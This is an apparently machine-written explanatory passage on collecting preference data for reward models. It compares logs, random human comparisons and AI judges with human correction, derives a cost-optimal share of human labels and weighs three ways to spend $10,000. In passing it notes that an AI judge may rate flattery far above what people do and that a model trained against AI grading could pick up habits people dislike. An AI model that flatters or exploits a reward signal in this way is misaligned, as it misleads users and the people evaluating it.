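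These methods estimate averages. For training, a small amount of designed data may also be enough to help. In the HH-RLHF experiment described earlier, breaking the link between prompt and objective in 10% of the examples improved one reward model considerably.

The simplest way to combine the two sources is to train the reward model on the log and use the random sample only to validate it. A thousand random comparisons are enough to measure the model's accuracy to within about three percentage points. They can also show how cautiously to train, as Upworthy's randomised tests did. The developer must keep these comparisons out of the training data for the test to be fair.

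### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough that a developer can have them label every comparison and pay people to correct their mistakes. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on AI labels, uses its scores to find comparisons that the AI probably got wrong, and sends those to people. This method matched the accuracy of full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels. At $1 per human label and one cent per AI label, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $750 instead of $10,000.

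*Skywork-Reward-V2* divided the work similarly on a larger scale. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, an automated process curated tens of millions more, and the team credits the human part with most of the improvement.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) also spends its budget for human labels on selected comparisons, but judges the result by how well the labels represent different kinds of people. High overall accuracy can hide an AI judge's repeated mistakes about a minority. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study whether to pay people to provide correct labels or to compare labels produced by an AI.

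Routing by difficulty works poorly when the AI judge is confidently wrong. If people rate only the cases where the judge is uncertain, their ratings might never show, for example, that the judge scores flattery much higher than people do. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimator that guards against this problem by giving every comparison some chance of going to the more expensive rater.

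The paper also derives the best share of comparisons to send to people at random, when the goal is to estimate an average vote:

share = √[(AI price / human price) × E / (V − E)]

V is the variance of the human votes, and E is the average squared gap between the AI's prediction and the human vote. If E is nearly as large as V, the formula no longer applies and people should label everything.

Suppose human votes split evenly, so V is 0.25, and an AI label costs 1% as much as a human one. If the AI judge is right 90% of the time and reports that probability as its confidence, E is 0.09. The developer should then send 7.5% of comparisons to people, which achieves a given precision at 46% of the cost of using people alone. If the judge is right 72% of the time, E is about 0.20. The developer should then send about 20% of comparisons to people, and the cost is 89% of that of using people alone.

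The lower figure may be more realistic for chat. Banerjee and colleagues' AI judge agreed with one human annotator on 72% of helpfulness comparisons and with another on 76%. On Chatbot Arena data, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach the same error. However, a larger AI model stood in for the human raters, and a small model can probably predict another AI's choices more easily than a person's.

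### Three ways to spend $10,000

Suppose a company already has a large log and wants to improve its chatbot. Human comparisons cost $1 and AI comparisons cost one cent.

| Plan | What it buys | Sampling error for an overall share | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 1,000,000 AI comparisons | ±0.1 points | Whether people agree with the AI judge |
| Random human labels only | 10,000 comparisons | ±1 point | Rare combinations and the effects of single features |
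| Mixed | 2,000 random comparisons, 2,000 edited pairs, 5,000 human labels on difficult pairs, 100,000 AI labels | ±2.2 points | Features nobody thought of editing |

The AI plan is the best place to start for a team that mainly wants a generally better model. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, AI-labelled data produced most of its improvement in the first few hundred dollars of spending. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, when it beat the best AI-labelled result for helpfulness on two of the three models. It never did so for summaries. But another AI model graded all the results, so a model would score higher for any habit that AI judges share a liking for but people dislike.

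They also found that, with a $13,000 budget, combining human and AI data gave worse average results than the better single source in nearly every case. On summaries, Llama models trained on mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for AI data alone. But they simply pooled the two sources in proportion to the money spent on each, whereas the mixed plan gives human labels separate jobs, as in *RLTHF*, where people correct the AI's likely errors. The mixed plan is the best of the three for a company that intends to train hard against the reward, because the random comparisons can reveal when the score no longer tracks people's judgement, though no published experiment has compared all three plans directly.

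The company could also spend nothing and train on the log, but this may make its model worse. One of the human datasets in Banerjee and colleagues' study was in effect a log. It consisted of Reddit comments, and a comment counted as preferred if it had outscored an earlier one on the same post. Training on these votes made all three models worse than before. Confounded votes may not be the main cause, though, because forum comments also differ in style from a chatbot's answers.

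Logs alone are enough when the remaining uncertainty would not change the company's decision. If 95% of users rate an answer and 80% of those approve, the share of all users who approve must lie between 76% and 81%, and an experiment would add little. Logs can also be enough to find faults, or to predict what the same users will prefer on the same kinds of questions if the model changes only slightly.
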